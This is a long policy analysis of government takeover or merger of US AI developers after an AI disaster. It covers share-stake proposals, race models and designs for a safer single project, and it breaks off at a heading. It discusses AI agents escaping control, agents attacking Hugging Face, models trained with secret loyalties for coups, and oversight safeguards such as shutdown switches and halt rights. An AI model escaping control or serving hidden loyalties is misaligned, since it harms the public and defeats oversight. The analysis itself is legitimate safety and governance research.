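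The Trump administration has considered a voluntary form of public ownership. According to the Reuters column, NOTUS reported in June that senior officials had talked to AI companies about giving shares to the government. Sam Altman of OpenAI took part in the talks. The returns could pay for public programs or dividends to households. The column also cites the historian Nicholas Mulder's estimate that governments worldwide have taken over more than half a trillion dollars in assets since 2020. Rivalry between states and worries about supply chains explain much of this, so the estimate shows that governments have become more willing to own companies but not how they respond to disasters.

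A month later, OpenAI reportedly proposed giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick describes the offer as a payment to avoid political attacks. He also asks how the money would ever reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell.

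A 5% stake would do little for safety, but a 50% stake might do much more because an owner with half the votes could probably block a dangerous training run. Sanders wants his fund to give the public a say in the future of AI.

But the fund would also have a reason not to use that power. If a long pause in training cut share prices by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion. This conflict of interest worries Kalash, and Realtid reports that it has also turned some supporters of stricter regulation against Sanders's plan.

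Sanders's supporters could reply that private shareholders can lose only what they invested, while the public would also suffer the catastrophe, so a public owner should be more willing to give up profit for safety. That is true of the public as a whole but may not be true of the fund's managers, whose careers could depend on annual returns. The law creating the fund would have to specify whether the managers should put safety first.

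### Plans to take control

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the state to take AI companies and pay their owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls this a question of sovereignty, meaning whether elected governments or a few very rich men will control advanced AI. He sees the Defense Production Act as the way to seize it.

His argument is mostly about safety and power. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and he thinks people who believe this should not be building AI for profit. He also distrusts the companies' leaders and fears that their products are becoming part of the national security system.

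Neither the Constitution nor the current act allows seizure without compensation. Confiscation would lower existential risk only if the new managers built less dangerous systems or took more care with them, which a change of owner does not guarantee. If advanced AI is a weapon of mass destruction, as Ackerman believes, seizing it would give that weapon to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which he also distrusts.

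The Schneier on Security essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) gives a more detailed plan for what would follow nationalization. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed financially, the government would split each company in two. Research and product development would go to public bodies modeled on the national laboratories and supervised by Congress. The data centers would become public utilities under local or regional ownership.

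Schneier and Sanders expect public laboratories to cooperate where the companies now compete. The government could limit training runs according to their cost and public benefit, and the laboratories would try to make AI that helps people instead of replacing them. These changes could reduce the danger of a race, though Schneier and Sanders mainly want to save money and energy, and they consider human-level AI fanciful.

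Two parts of the plan could work against safety. The plan is for the most important models to be open, and if that meant publishing their weights, criminals could use the models too. Researchers would also earn civil service rates, and anyone who objected could leave, which would make it even harder to keep experienced staff.

Schneier and Sanders published the essay in the summer, when they doubted that investors would keep supporting the two companies. Investors have since valued both so highly that the condition for the plan looks unlikely to be met. A disaster could make it more likely by driving investors away, and Congress would then have a plan to work from.

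### The case against government ownership

Adam Thierer opposes both full state ownership of AI developers and government shareholdings or profit-sharing deals in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. He calls the first "hard" nationalization and the second "soft", a narrower use of "soft" than usual. He thinks both would let officials decide which companies deserve support and which technical ideas developers pursue. He believes competition finds good ideas that no planner could have picked in advance.

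Thierer also warns that state control of information technology endangers free speech and other liberties. This is his most relevant point for existential risk, because a government that owned the leading models could use them against its critics. His argument about innovation is less clear-cut, because a slower developer would delay dangerous products as well as useful ones, unless a foreign rival developed the dangerous ones first.

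He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to all companies. Taxes are a good answer to Sanders's argument about fairness, since the government can tax AI profits and give the money to workers without owning stock. General rules could also answer part of Ackerman's safety argument, if regulators could enforce them inside the laboratories. But Thierer's objection hardly applies to a small, non-voting stake.

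### What industry insiders expect

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for the political reaction to an AI disaster. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event in the next six to 12 months. The executives thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that shut down banking, internet connections or even power and water. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

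This forecast is hard to judge because Curi does not say how many insiders she spoke to, how confident they were or what they counted as a major event. The insiders know about unreleased models, but they also talk to one another and may share the same mistakes. Some security experts are skeptical of the worst warnings. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI* quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called Dario Amodei's scenario of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched". Even if Notch is right, a trigger disaster could still happen, because a long regional blackout would require much less than a takeover of the internet.

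According to Curi, the companies' planners did not predict nationalization. They assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly. They expected Congress to struggle to do this, because the economy now depends heavily on data center construction and anyone can already download many capable models. Taking over OpenAI or Anthropic would not remove the copies people have already downloaded either.

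No well-documented forecast gives the probability of a takeover if an AI disaster happens. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028, but his prediction was not conditional on a disaster. A prediction market on whether the government will nationalize a developer by 2030 would not be conditional on one either.

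Such a market's price could still help if traders also estimated the chance of a disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they put the chance of nationalization by 2030 at 3% and the chance of a disaster by then at 20%. If nationalization could happen only after a disaster, its probability after one would be 0.03 ÷ 0.20, or 15%. If a third of that 3% came from cases without a disaster, it would be 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 10%. A low market price can therefore be compatible with a much higher chance of nationalization after a disaster.

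The rule for settling the bets would matter just as much. If it required the government to own half of a company, Sanders's fund would count even if the fund never interfered with a training run. Federal supervisors running a privately owned laboratory would not count, although they would have far more control over its models.

### How disasters change what governments do

In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how disasters affect politics, the political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. A blackout caused by AI agents would qualify, but a slow increase in AI fraud would not. A focusing event gives people who already wanted change a better chance of being heard. People who benefit from the existing rules usually try to present the event as an isolated accident.

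Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depended heavily on which groups had organized around the issue. Congress had argued about oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The law required new tankers to have double hulls and made companies pay more for spills, but left the tankers privately owned.

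After an AI disaster, Congress would probably start with proposals that already had organized supporters. Curi reports that AI companies are trying to educate members of Congress now to influence the laws that would follow a catastrophe. The proposals she lists include a pause in advanced AI development, a ban on superintelligence and a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced systems. The kill switch has support in both parties and from some companies, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

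A public shareholding would be an odd response to a cyberattack, because owning half of a company's stock would not have stopped the attackers. The 69% support for Sanders's plan is therefore a poor guide to what Americans would want right after an attack. The 81% support for letting the government block risky releases is more relevant, because that power is aimed at the danger.

Even very popular measures can fail after a disaster. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate the following April, six short of the 60 it needed. The measure's opponents were a well-organized minority who cared more about the issue than most supporters did. AI companies have the money to organize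 similar resistance, and few voters feel strongly about who owns them.

Governments can also adopt measures that many voters dislike. A Democratic aide told Curi that the parties had worked together in the 2008 financial crisis, but the House of Representatives at first rejected the bank rescue after many angry calls from voters. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. An AI attack that kept doing damage could put Congress under similar pressure, whatever people had told pollsters beforehand.

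Polls from 2026 may underestimate how many people would accept a takeover in the first weeks after an AI disaster, because a disaster can change opinions. Americans' trust in the federal government rose to its highest level in about three decades after the September 11 attacks, then fell back quickly. Public support would not be enough by itself, though. If the disaster happened in 2027, Trump would still be president, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to pass a law over his veto.

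## The strategic argument over one project or several

People who debate whether one project would be safer than several have to reason from incentives. One of the fullest attempts is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do almost any intellectual work people do. Hadshar and Davidson define centralization as either merging all Western AGI projects, which are mostly American, or shutting down every project except the leader. They compare this with having several regulated projects and examine how it would affect races between domestic companies, the race with China, the theft of model weights, and power concentration.

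### Races between American companies

A single project would have no domestic rival, so most of the pressure to cut safety work would disappear. Hadshar and Davidson still expect only a modest benefit, with less racing at home but maybe not much less. Teams inside one project could compete with each other, and regulators could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety by giving companies a reason to look for faults in one another's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

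The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed their own work, so competition does not rule out caution. But both then asked for rules that would also bind their competitors, presumably because caution was putting them at a disadvantage. Customers reward only the safety they can see. A buyer may notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but cannot know whether a model running inside the laboratory has tried to escape its controls. Competition for customers is therefore unlikely to do much to prevent loss of control.

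### The race with China

A country that is far ahead can stop and test its systems without losing its lead, while one that is barely ahead may feel it cannot. A merger would pool all the American companies' chips in one project, which should speed up the work and lengthen the lead over China. Going faster early on could therefore let the United States go more slowly later, when AI systems become dangerous.

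Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States is six months ahead of China and that pooling its developers' chips saves four months. The United States could then pause for up to ten months before China caught up. But if China also merged its developers and saved four months, the US lead would still be six months. Both countries would reach dangerous AI four months sooner, with less time for safety research.

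Hadshar and Davidson suggest other reasons the lead might not grow. A merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead. Hadshar and Davidson consider the overall effect unclear, but their best guess is that the race would intensify.

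The political difficulty of pausing may be the most serious problem, because a lead reduces risk only if someone uses it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could use part of it for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right aims. Such a government might build a lead and never use any of it for safety.

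### Theft of model weights

A single project would have fewer security systems to break into, a bigger security budget and closer help from government agencies. But its model weights would be worth more than any one company's, so spies would probably attack sooner and try harder. A large enough project might also have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies had combined. Hadshar and Davidson can't tell which effect would be larger.

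Whether a merger would protect model weights from theft probably depends on who is trying to steal them. China has skilled hackers and would have a very strong motive, so it might get the weights despite a merger. Criminals and terrorists have fewer resources and would be more likely to fail. A merger might therefore do more to prevent misuse than to protect the American lead.

Good security doesn't necessarily require a merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to stop state-backed thieves without government help. The government could give that help to several companies, or require all of them to meet its standards. Critics answer that a thief needs only one copy of a model and will go to the least secure company. One careless company could indeed undo the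 others' work, but this is a reason to merge only if some companies can't meet a high standard and the government is unwilling to close them.

### Power concentration and the risk of a coup

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any company has now, and no domestic competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. Without competition for customers, it would have less reason to offer good models quickly and cheaply, and could keep the most capable ones for itself. It would probably also be closer to the government, since a president can pay close attention to one organization more easily than to six.

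All of this would make a coup easier, especially if AI systems had replaced many of the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Someone inside the project might also train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public but followed one person's orders when it mattered. If there were several developers, rival experts would be more likely to notice this, and the rivals' models might help people resist a coup.

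In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the arguments of people who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence. Those people assume that superintelligence could overpower any foreign army. If it could, the few people who controlled it could also overpower their fellow citizens.

Even with several companies, the head of one could try to seize power, and one company could pull so far ahead that its competitors no longer mattered. Hadshar and Davidson propose outside oversight of the leading company and a duty to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The company might also have to sell its rivals the weights of older models, trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). They think such measures could make the danger very small if governments carried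 them out well. But no government has tried them, and a company close to overwhelming power would have strong reason to resist.

A single project could have similar limits, such as a ban on political lobbying or a duty to let private companies sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules less reliable than competition. A company that hoards its best model may lose customers to a rival. A single project would have no rivals, so it could break its rules without consequence unless someone was able to punish it.

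### Why the verdict could be wrong

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing AI development is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they could easily be wrong. They believe it would do little to prevent loss of control, since China would speed up and regulators could manage the American companies without it. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems with aims their developers did not intend, below 10%, but recognize that many people's estimates are higher.

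An invented example shows why that estimate matters. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a quarter, but would create a 4% chance of permanent dictatorship in any future where people kept control. If the risk of losing control was 8% without a merger, a merger would raise the total risk of either outcome from 8% to about 9.8%. If the risk of losing control was 40%, a merger would lower the total to 32.8%. The two effects cancel out when the original risk is about 14%.

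A high estimate of the danger does not by itself justify a merger. If Hadshar and Davidson are right that merging would barely reduce the risk of losing control of AI, a merger would raise the total risk even if that estimate were 40%. Their critics therefore also have to show that fewer projects would make dangerous AI less likely.

One argument for a single project is that developing AI is like drawing balls from an urn. Each new system may turn out well or badly, and a single bad one could cause a catastrophe if attackers have a big enough advantage over defenders. More projects mean more draws. If each of five projects had an independent 3% chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance of at least one such system would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

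But the projects' risks are probably not independent. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect all of them. If the five projects always succeeded or failed together, the risk would be 3% whether there were five or one. A single project might also train many models, each of which would be another draw. The urn argument is strongest when the danger comes from carelessness, because then the least careful company can endanger everyone, but a merger would help only if that company's managers did not end up running the merged project.

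Other critics think a merger would slow progress greatly, which would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. A single project might choose one technical approach and underfund the rest. One critic points to nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until most of the money went to one reactor design, the tokamak. Others reply that fusion progress was slow because the problem was hard, and that recent progress owes more to better magnets and electronics than to a wider choice of designs. A slower American project would reduce risk only until a less careful developer elsewhere overtook it.

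The result also depends on whether one compares the two arrangements at the same date or at the same level of AI capability. With pooled chips, a merged project might have a more capable system in 2028 than any separate company would have had, and so look more dangerous that year. It is fairer to compare how much safety work each would have done by the time it reached the same capability.

Regulating several companies could also fail. Hadshar and Davidson thought in 2024 that it was "pretty feasible". Two years later, however, Congress had passed none of the five rules that Dario Amodei wanted, and the White House Accord was voluntary. This weakens the case for keeping several companies, at least in normal times. A disaster might persuade Congress to act, which would strengthen that case again.

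A government that can't regulate five companies may not run a single project well either. Hadshar and Davidson note that a good outcome depends on a competent government whether there is one project or several. Some people who see advantages in a single project oppose starting one now because they expect President Trump to put someone in charge who doesn't take the dangers seriously.

### How rival states might react

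The United States could not hide a takeover of its leading AI developers, and China would have to interpret it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a national race to superintelligence could start a war. They adopt the assumptions of the race's supporters that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival, because it might allow the United States to disable their nuclear weapons. They might attack data centers or chip factories before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

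Foreign spies might also steal the project's research, which would let rivals keep up and leave the United States with little gain. If security was good enough to stop them, rivals might conclude that force was their only option. The United States could try to hide its progress, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that it could conceal the energy use, supply chains and staff of such a large project. A rival that thought it could win the race itself would have less reason to attack, but the race would then be too close for anyone to spend much time on safety.

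Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the same threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power can disrupt a rival's attempt at superintelligence through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, physical strikes, so each has a reason not to make the attempt. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and deny that they are calling for attacks.

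A single project would be an obvious target for such sabotage, especially if the government moved most of its chips to a few secure sites. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that MAIM could hold AI back for long. Some progress comes from better algorithms and chips, and it's hard to see how threats against large projects would stop those improvements. If the projects became very hard to hack, states could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

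Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a state might not attack. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's program, and China and the United States seem unlikely to bomb a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. A government might still take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence now, although they think it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

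China therefore seems more likely to respond to an American takeover by speeding up its own AI effort than by sabotage, and more likely to turn to sabotage than to war. Its response would depend largely on what the United States did after taking control. China would have less to fear if the United States halted its largest training runs and let foreign inspectors verify the halt than if it moved the chips used for those runs to a military base.

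Whether both countries would hold back depends on how much each values winning. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* points on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). A state should therefore hold back if *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%.

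With these numbers, even a very suspicious government should hold back, but only because winning alone is worth so little. If the lone racer got 9 points, *p* would have to exceed 50% for holding back to be the better choice. If it got more than 10, racing would always be better, and promises of restraint would be worthless unless they could be enforced. A takeover could raise the value officials place on winning alone, because leaders who expect to control superintelligence personally may value victory more than the companies or the public would.

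### An accident, terrorist misuse or a foreign attack

These arguments mostly compare one project with several, regardless of what led to the merger. After a disaster, its cause would affect both the case for a takeover and how officials ran it.

If a developer's own AI system escaped its controls and killed people, many experts would raise their estimates of the risk of loss of control. That would strengthen the case for a merger, which in the invented example becomes the better choice when the estimated risk reaches about 14%. China's government might be frightened too, and the two countries could use the AI incident channel announced in September to discuss slowing down together. But a merger would address the cause of the accident only indirectly. If all developers used the flawed method that caused it, the merged project would have the same flaw, and stopping training until someone understood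 it would be more useful. If one company had been careless, the government could shut down that company.

If terrorists used a model to build a weapon, officials would mainly want to restrict access and protect model weights, and a single project could help with both. Hadshar and Davidson count selling fewer AI services as a disadvantage of centralizing. In this case it would partly be a benefit, though hospitals and computer security teams might also lose access. But a merger would not recall models that people had already downloaded. Strict release rules and common security standards could prevent much of the same misuse without a merger.

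An attack that officials blamed on a rival state would probably lead to the most dangerous kind of takeover. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Officials who fear Chinese dominance as much as loss of control would build it. An attack might raise their estimate for China from 20% to 50%, and they might then accept a 40% chance of losing control. Their project would probably be secret and military, and they would be very reluctant to pause it.

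Officials could also blame the wrong party. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. If agents from an American laboratory attacked a power grid, officials might suspect Chinese hackers for at least as long. A government that took over its developers during that time could start a race with China when the real problem was that an American laboratory had lost control of its own agents.

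### Designs for a safer single project

Some people think a single project is inevitable, so planners should concentrate on making it a good one. They expect training to become too expensive for more than one developer, or national security to force a merger. Hadshar and Davidson disagree. They argue that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and still cover their costs, and that the government could work with both through contracts. Hadshar and Davidson still support planning for a single project, because they think the difference between good and bad versions matters more than the number of projects.

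The project could be limited to pre-training (the long first stage of training) and safety testing. Several private companies would then adapt the models for particular uses and compete to sell them. The companies would no longer race to train ever larger models, and the project could not charge customers monopoly prices or use the profits for lobbying.

This design is weakest between training a model and sharing it. During those weeks or months, the project would have the most powerful AI in the country to itself, and its managers could use it secretly or refuse to hand it over. Companies can also add dangerous abilities when they adapt a model, so regulators would still have to supervise them.

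Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven sets of safeguards for a project under direct government control. She wants any worried technical employee to be able to halt a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt. At fixed points, such as before pre-training or before the project used a new model in its own research, engineers would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue. The board would include civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it the legal power to stop the project.

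Warnings would have to reach the people with that power. Hastings-Woodhouse models this on an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagree with a decision would be able to stay anonymous while a representative argues their case before independent experts. Auditors would check whether the safety measures work, and a separate team would estimate the remaining danger, so that people who want to continue would not be assessing the risks themselves.

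Another office would track China's progress and prepare for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of model weights or an attempted coup inside the project. Its staff would not help build the models, so they would have less reason to exaggerate how close China was. Of the last two sets of safeguards, one concerns technology for verifying international agreements and the other concerns limits on how much AI may speed up its own development. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it.

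This plan would probably require long pauses. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers cannot yet produce a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, and she thinks the project should wait until they can. A government that had merged its developers to beat China might not wait that long. Apart from the plan for a coup, she leaves power concentration out of scope, so her safeguards do not address Hadshar and Davidson's main objection.

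Sharing control with other countries might work better than a national project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He thinks it could be more legitimate and secure than a project run by one company or country, and less hostile to outsiders. It would start with a pilot project, grow gradually and eventually absorb the remaining developers.

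Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives a more detailed plan modeled on Intelsat, an international organization for communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found the project and ban the largest training runs outside it. With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. But choosing a developer, deploying a model or setting limits on whom the AI may serve would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Each founder would store part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches for shutting down the data centers.

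A president who seized control of this project would still face foreign leaders who could turn it off, which is a stronger check than a domestic board. China might be harder to reassure because, although the plan would invite it to invest and promise it a share of the benefits, the United States and its allies would still control the most powerful AI. The author became more hesitant about the plan after first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seemed more likely to solve misalignment.

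### Which safeguards could survive an emergency

| Safeguard | Who would have to set it up | Who could defeat it in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may halt a training run | Project managers | Project managers |
| Safety board with binding powers | Congress | A president who chose loyal members or ignored its rulings |
| Private companies sell access | Congress or the project | Whoever held the newest weights |
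| Foreign shutdown switches | Allied governments, by treaty | A US government that moved the work to data centers outside allied control |
| Independent developer outside the project | Nobody, since such companies already exist | A government that later closed it or merged it into the project |

The safeguards that officials could introduce fastest would also be the easiest to cancel. An order giving every engineer the right to stop a training run could take effect on the first day and might prevent an accident, but managers under pressure to beat China might start treating each halt as sabotage. To address this, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the project could instead let staff request a pause, which others would review quickly. That would reduce the danger of sabotage, but reviewers could refuse a pause that was needed to prevent an accident.

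Stronger safeguards would take longer. Belfield expects institutions like those he proposes to take years or decades to build, whereas Congress voted to replace private airport screeners about ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. An emergency project would therefore almost certainly begin without foreign shutdown switches, unless governments had already negotiated them. Forethought's international plan includes a draft treaty partly because a sudden event could change political opinion before anyone had time to write one.

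A board could start sooner if Congress included it in the emergency law. Congress could also require the project to stop new training runs until the Senate had confirmed the board's members, so that a president who left the seats empty would delay his own project. Congress would probably keep this requirement in the first weeks after an accident, when legislators wanted caution, but it would be much harder to defend after a foreign attack, when the delay could look like weakness.

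The government could keep one capable developer outside the project without creating a new institution. It could take over the company responsible for the disaster, halt dangerous training runs everywhere, and leave at least one competitor in private hands with its staff and existing models. That company's experts could check the project's claims, and researchers who refused an order would have somewhere else to work. The drawbacks are that some domestic competition would remain and another set of weights would need protection, but the country would not have to rely on officials to restore competition after they had grown used to its absence.

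## What race models say about fewer developers

In mathematical models of AI races, each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed, knowing that its rivals face the same choice. In most of these models, having fewer developers makes a disaster less likely if nothing else changes. But a government takeover could also make the remaining rivals more afraid of each other winning, which can cancel that benefit.

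### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

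The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If *μ* is 1, a team with no capability that skipped every precaution would tie with the most capable team possible if that team took them all. If *μ* is 5, skipping precautions can make up only a small part of the largest capability gaps.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

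The simplest case assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A developer may know its budget and staff but not which methods will succeed. Under this assumption, all teams face the same choice, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a safety level that no team would gain by changing alone.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is therefore *ε*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the paper's result:

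*s = μ/(ne)*, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win. A team that expects to lose has little reason to protect the world from its own AI, but it still gains as much from a little extra speed.

### Merging five developers into one

Suppose five domestic developers and one foreign developer are racing, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.3. The formula gives a safety level of 1/(6 × 0.3), or about 0.56, and a 44% risk of disaster. The government then merges the five domestic developers, which leaves two teams.

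If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50%, so the merger makes the race more dangerous. If enmity rises only to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero. With *μ* fixed, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. That product was 1.8 before the merger, so with two teams left, the merger lowers the risk only if enmity ends below 0.9.

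The example shows how much extra hostility a merger can cause before it does more harm than good. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real developers.

Armstrong and colleagues favor mergers in most cases and list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. That makes sense if the hostile teams merge with each other. But a national takeover would merge the domestic companies and leave out the foreign rival, which might see the new project as a military threat.

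A merger could raise average enmity even if nobody became more hostile. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but an American company probably fears a Chinese victory more than a victory by another American company. Suppose each domestic developer has an enmity of 0.2 towards its four domestic rivals and 0.7 towards the foreign one. Its average is 0.3, as in the example. The merger removes the four domestic rivalries, so the average rises to 0.7. With two teams, the risk is then about 29%. That is still lower than 44%, but the reduction is much smaller than it would be if enmity stayed at 0.3.

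### What the rivals know about each other

The race becomes more dangerous when teams learn how capable they are. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. Less capable teams therefore skip more precautions to stay in the race. With six teams and an enmity of 0.3, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.4.

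If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its payoff would then be about *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. This level falls as the lead shrinks, so a close race is very dangerous.

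The table applies the paper's formulas to the same merger, again with *μ* = 1.

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six developers, enmity 0.3 | 44% | 66% | 56% |
| Two developers, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two developers, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The merger lowers risk if enmity ends below | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

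The merger eliminates the risk only if the teams know nothing about their capabilities. The last column is probably closer to the present situation, since companies sell their models and outsiders test them. A secret government project would move the race towards the middle column. If the merger raised enmity to 0.5 and also made the race secret, the risk would stay at about 56%, because secrecy would cancel the benefit of having fewer developers.

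Having fewer teams can even raise the risk, but only where capability counts for much more than corner-cutting (a high *μ*). If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a risk of about 1.3% for five teams and 3% for two.

### What pooled computing power does to the gap

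In the example, the merged project's capability comes from the same range as any single company's, so the project gains nothing from combining the five companies' chips. A real project would presumably be at least as capable as the best company it absorbed. If it only matched that company, its expected capability would be 0.83, against 0.5 for the foreign developer, and the average gap between the top two teams would rise from 0.14 before the merger to 0.38 afterwards.

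If the developers all know each other's capabilities, the leader can use this gap to take more precautions. Extending the paper's formula to this case raises the break-even enmity from 0.75 to about 0.87, so the merger could cause more hostility and still lower the risk. But if the foreign developer had been ahead, pooling might only bring the two sides level, which is the most dangerous position.

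A longer lead can also make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If their enmity is moderate, or the lagging state has little capability, the lagging state uses the technology only if it catches up. But a capable and very hostile state may use it while still behind, because it sees no safer way to win. In that case, catching up lowers the risk to both states.

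China could be such a rival if it felt threatened by an American project. Pooling American chips would then give the United States time to be careful, but it would also give China a reason to take reckless risks. The Armstrong model excludes this danger when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, because the leader always wins and need not fear a desperate attempt by the team behind.

Developers with more computing power could also do more safety work. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner in this model, but its effect on that risk depends on the number of firms. Extra resources are more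 likely to improve safety when there are few firms, according to a University of Chicago article about the work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

That result supports a merger that pools chips, if its managers want safety. The same model also supports a less drastic policy. The government could enter the race with its own project that put safety ahead of speed, and private companies would respond by becoming more cautious. No company would have to merge, but the government would have to resist using its project to win.

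### Luck and careless losers

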